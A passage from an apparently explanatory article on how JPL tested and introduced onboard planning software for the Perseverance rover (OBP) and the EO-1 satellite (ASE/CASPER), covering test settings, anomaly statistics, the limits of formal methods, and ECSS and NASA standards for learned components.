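4. They searched the results for any behaviour they could not explain.
5. They presented the results in a second review. The tests counted as evidence only after the test leads approved them.

The campaign found and resolved 57 anomalies, some by changing the code and others by giving operators a rule for avoiding the problem. Reich and Chien later gave slightly different figures: 59 problem reports, 35 activities with 182 test cases, and 139 requirements and guidance items passed.

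The team used four test settings, each more realistic than the last:

| Setting | OBP | Other flight software | Flight computer | Battery, heating, motors and instruments |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plansim | Real | Simulated | Simulated | Simulated |
| Workstation Testset | Real | Real | Simulated | Simulated |
| Mission System Testbed | Real | Real | Real | Simulated |
| Vehicle System Testbed, a nearly identical rover on Earth | Real | Real | Real | Real |

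Engineers ran most of the official tests in the Workstation Testset, where they could run many at once. They kept the slower test setups for tests that needed real hardware, such as measuring how fast OBP ran on the flight computer. Several of the critical anomalies involved heating, so engineers fed OBP artificial temperatures that followed a Martian day or the warming of a motor. Even the rover on Earth could not fully replace these tests, because it works in thicker, warmer air than Perseverance does.

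Because testing came so long after landing, the team had hundreds of real plans to work with. It converted plans from sols 100 to 600 into OBP's format and reran them with OBP in control. For a driving campaign on sols 385 to 410, engineers also compared how far the rover would have driven under each system.

These records replaced formal Monte Carlo testing, in which a program simulates many runs with random variations. Reich and Chien write that random tests would have been critical if OBP had taken control at landing. Real plans contain realistic combinations of temperature, battery charge and delay that a random generator might miss. But 500 sols is only about three-quarters of a Martian year, and people had written those plans for fixed start times, so they could not show how operators would later use OBP's flexibility.

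### One failed activity in a chain of five

Operators can make one activity depend on another in several ways, and a poor choice could let a single failure cancel much of a sol. One test used five activities with these conditions:

- A and B could run without waiting for anything else.
- C could run only if A had succeeded and B had finished.
- D could run once C had finished, or if C was not in the schedule.
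- E could run once D had finished, or if D was not in the schedule.

A test engineer sent a command that made activity A fail. OBP then dropped activity C, which needed A to succeed, but activities D and E could still run. In another test, D had a stricter condition that required C to have finished, and OBP could not schedule D because C was never going to run.

The looser condition also preserves the order of activities, because if C is still in the schedule, D cannot start before it. The engineers responsible for driving planned to arrange their activities this way.

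The team also tested a dependency on an activity that did not exist. Suppose B may run only if X is not in the schedule, and X appears in neither the current plan nor the last two. OBP treats the condition as false, even though X is absent, and leaves B out. A mistyped identifier can therefore block an activity but cannot release one by accident.

### Proving that the scheduler stops

Tests cannot establish that a calculation always ends, because engineers can try only some of the possible inputs. JPL proved that OBP's scheduler always ends by examining each part of the algorithm. Every part works through something of limited size, such as the list of activities, the timelines or the heating periods, and OBP does not backtrack. The number of steps in a cycle therefore has an upper limit, which engineers can calculate from those sizes.

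The heating table described earlier was essential to the proof, because the calculation it replaced had no guaranteed end.

The proof covers only the scheduler's own calculation. It does not establish that a schedule is good or that the battery reading behind it is correct. A proof of this kind would not have ruled out a deadlock between threads like the one in Remote Agent.

JPL's designers estimated how much work each possible algorithm would take to verify, and these estimates influenced their choices, including the fixed commit window. Waldram (2025) explains in *Mars 2020 Simple Planner Operations Rollout* that the team never switched on two finished features, expanding activities and switch groups, which were among the three designed to use spare energy on the same sol. The reasons varied, but in each case the team decided the benefit did not justify the effort of testing the feature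 and preparing operators to use it.

### How OBP took over Perseverance

JPL first tried the whole process, from planning to execution, on the rover on Earth in July and November 2022. The second trial included the first drive under OBP's control. Between May and July 2023, the team ran three trials on Mars:

1. OBP controlled Perseverance for about 30 minutes, using dummy activities that moved no hardware. It started activities early and late, stopped some that ran too long, and then gave up control.
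2. The second trial added radio contacts, sleeping, waking and heating, again with dummy activities.
3. OBP ran the rover for an entire sol of real scientific and engineering work.

An operational readiness test followed from 2 to 14 August. The team rehearsed with the mission's normal staffing, deadlines and tools, but the rover on Earth carried out the plans. As on Mars, the team had to use the results of one sol to plan the next. It fully met every objective except the one on heating that continued from one plan into the next, which it met only partly.

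More than 150 mission members took part in training, which had seven sessions and over ten hours of material. For about the first six months of operations, a specialist called the OBP Chair also helped the team write plans and interpret what the rover had done.

OBP took control on 5 October 2023. In the first release, activities could start early or late and take more or less time, but they stayed in the order operators had chosen. The second release could reorder them and add optional ones.

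### The record since the handover

Chien described OBP's anomalies up to September 2025 as very few. Waldram reports that 25 of the mission's 159 reports of unexpected incidents from October 2023 to March 2025 involved the new planning system, including its tools on the ground. Six of the 25 concerned activities that failed. Waldram attributes 3.5 of those six to heating, 1.5 to OBP's flight software and 1 to a ground process, apparently using halves where causes overlapped. The heating problems included mistakes in files that people on Earth prepared with new scripts.

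All of these accounts come from people who developed OBP or introduced it to the mission. They are unlikely to be wrong about some facts, such as whether the rover went back to master sequences. (Waldram mentions one return besides the solar conjunction, for a flight software update rather than an anomaly.) The claim of "very few anomalies" is less certain because people can report only the problems they notice. If OBP wrongly dropped a low-priority photograph, operators might assume that the rover had run short of energy.

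Even if the reports are complete and there were no forced returns to master sequences in 656 sols, the true rate could still be as high as about one every 220 sols (the upper limit at 95% confidence).

### How ASE's team chose its tests

ASE's engineers could not rely on past plans in the same way, because no one had run a satellite like this before. They listed 38 things that could vary. Twenty-two described the satellite, such as whether an instrument's cover was open, and 16 described its work, such as how long a target stayed in view. Even if each had only a normal and a failed value, there were 2³⁸ combinations, or about 275 billion. At two hours per test, one testbed would have needed 63 million years to run them all. The team had two months for testing and, after allowing for analysis and repeat tests, time for about 2,400 runs.

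JPL describes three sets of tests that covered different parts of this space.

The engineers gave each of the 38 parameters five values: its normal value, the two ends of its acceptable range, and an extreme beyond each end. Changing one parameter at a time took about 150 tests and made the cause of a failure easy to find. But some failures occur only when two things go wrong together. The parameters formed 703 pairs, each with 25 combinations of values, for a total of 17,575 cases. Each test sets every parameter, so it covers one combination for every pair. The team therefore planned to cover the pairs in fewer than 100 tests, using a method that Remote Agent's developers had also used.

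**Random tests** checked ordinary operations, which the coverage tests largely neglected. A program picked values that were mostly near the normal ones. For example, an image normally took 8 seconds, with an acceptable range of 4 to 12. The program drew imaging times from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 2 seconds, so about 95% fell within that range.

**Environmental tests.** The simulator also altered readings while a plan was running, either at a set time or partway through an activity, to check how ASE responded to unexpected changes.

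Chien and colleagues report that each new version of ASE typically needed about 100 successful system tests on workstations before it moved to more realistic equipment. Test software automatically detected crashes, broken constraints and goals that CASPER failed to achieve. Finding and fixing these problems could take several hundred runs.

### From ground-made plans to onboard triggers

ASE took control of its observations in three stages:

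- In July 2003, EO-1 carried out commands that CASPER had generated on the ground.
- From October 2003 to February 2004, CASPER planned on board, but only for images and transmissions that people had requested.
- From spring 2004, ASE analysed images on board and scheduled follow-up observations itself.

During the third stage, the team also tested whether ASE could safely delete cloudy images. ASE decided whether to delete each image, but a dummy activity replaced the deletion, and the satellite sent the image to Earth so people could check the decision against it. AstroForge plans a similar test of its Solo software on DeepSpace-2, in shadow mode.

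To meet JPL's modest formal standard for success, ASE had to take an image, transmit data, decide which data to keep, and choose a follow-up target, each five times. It completed all 20 demonstrations by May 2004. However, five successes in five attempts are consistent with a failure rate as high as 45% for each task, at 95% confidence. The thousands of observations that followed were much better evidence of ASE's reliability.

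By July 2005, JPL had recorded about 25 anomalies in 22 months, four of which caused the mission to lose images. Errors in ASE's model of the EO-1 satellite were the most common type. Many of these errors went undetected in ground tests because the simulators were based on wrong assumptions about how the satellite behaved.

In one case, the instruments received their commands several seconds late, a serious delay for an eight-second image. The testbed simulated the instruments in software, so the delay first appeared in flight. Engineers corrected the model to send the commands earlier. JPL notes that ASE began as an experiment and had not gone through all the tests normally required for software that runs a satellite full-time.

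### What formal methods can establish

Formal methods use mathematics or exhaustive analysis to show that software has a given property. They can find errors that a sample of tests would miss, as a model checker did in Remote Agent's executive in 1997. Perseverance's programmers used model checking and static analysis on the flight software. In static analysis, a program searches code for mistakes without running it. The programmers also used tools that checked for memory errors during tests.

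Applying these methods to a whole planner is much harder. To explore every state of EO-1, a model checker would have to check at least the 275 billion combinations above, and that number doesn't account for when each change happened. Engineers can shrink the problem by leaving out details, but they may then miss an error in one of them.

Engineers also have to state the property they want to prove. For example, they might prove that CASPER never plans a turn while an instrument's cover is open. The proof applies only to the cover's state in CASPER's model, so if a faulty sensor reports that an open cover is closed, CASPER can still schedule a dangerous turn. Errors in the model were ASE's most common problem in flight, and proving that CASPER followed its model would have left most of them in place.

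### Surprises and unfamiliar images

ASE's random tests, like the simulated Neptune flybys, varied only what engineers had put into the simulator, so no number of runs would have exposed the wrong transceiver limit.

Image detectors are also hard to test without real data. ASE's team had Hyperion images with smoke in them, which showed that smoke could confuse the flood detector. A mission to an unexplored moon has no such archive. Its engineers can test a plume detector on simulated plumes, but a high score may mean very little if real plumes look different.

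Engineers can add a check that flags images unlike those used in training, so that the software could send them to Earth instead of acting on them. But engineers can test this check only on unfamiliar images they have found or invented. Shadow mode, in which the software processes live data without controlling the spacecraft, helps more because it uses real data that nobody selected, though only from places the spacecraft has reached.

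### Standards for learned components

For most learned components, the specific guidance available is still advisory. The *Machine learning handbook* (2024) from ECSS, the body that writes common European space standards, provides guidelines for European space projects but excludes software in the highest category of criticality, which covers life-critical functions. ECSS distinguishes learned models from systems with handwritten rules, which engineers can inspect and test under the ordinary software standards. CASPER and OBP are closer to the handwritten kind, so much of the difficulty with neural networks does not apply to them.

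For learned models, ECSS accepts that complete verification is typically not feasible. It advises projects to follow the existing standards as far as possible and to place the model inside a "safety cage", a form of runtime assurance. It also lists seven unsolved challenges:

- relating a model's statistical accuracy to safety targets;
- keeping the system working after a fault;
- specifying exactly what the model should do;
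- obtaining good, representative data;
- explaining the model's decisions;
- handling abnormal or unfamiliar inputs;
- choosing methods that can verify the result.

Strict safety targets are hard to verify by testing alone, partly because of the amount of testing required. An aircraft's target may allow less than one catastrophe per billion flight hours. To demonstrate that with 95% confidence, engineers would need about 3 billion flight hours without a catastrophe, which is more than 340,000 years. Testing a detector on a few thousand images provides far less evidence than this.

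ESA has a project to develop verification methods for three uses: finding anomalies in telemetry, navigating by camera and observing the Earth. ESA intends the work to help extend the handbook. In October 2025, ECSS (2025) also listed a formal standard for machine learning software among documents in production or planned.

The general European software standard, revised in April 2025 (ECSS, 2025), covers all software in a space system, including learned components. Each project decides which of the standard's requirements apply, a process called tailoring. The requirements it keeps can be binding, but they were not written for learned models.

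NASA similarly treats AI as subject to the same development processes as other software, because AI runs as software. Its binding rules are NPR 7150.2, on software engineering, and NASA-STD-8739.8, on software assurance and safety. An electronic handbook (NASA, 2026) brings them together, and NASA describes it as practical guidance for meeting them.

NASA recommends that projects keep AI out of safety-critical functions unless the appropriate authority has approved a documented safety case and measures to control the risks. A safety case is a reasoned argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. This is a recommendation until NASA changes its policy, so a project that ignores it has not necessarily broken a rule. A private mission such as Autonomy-1 would not automatically have to follow NASA's requirements or ECSS's standards, although a contract could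 impose them.
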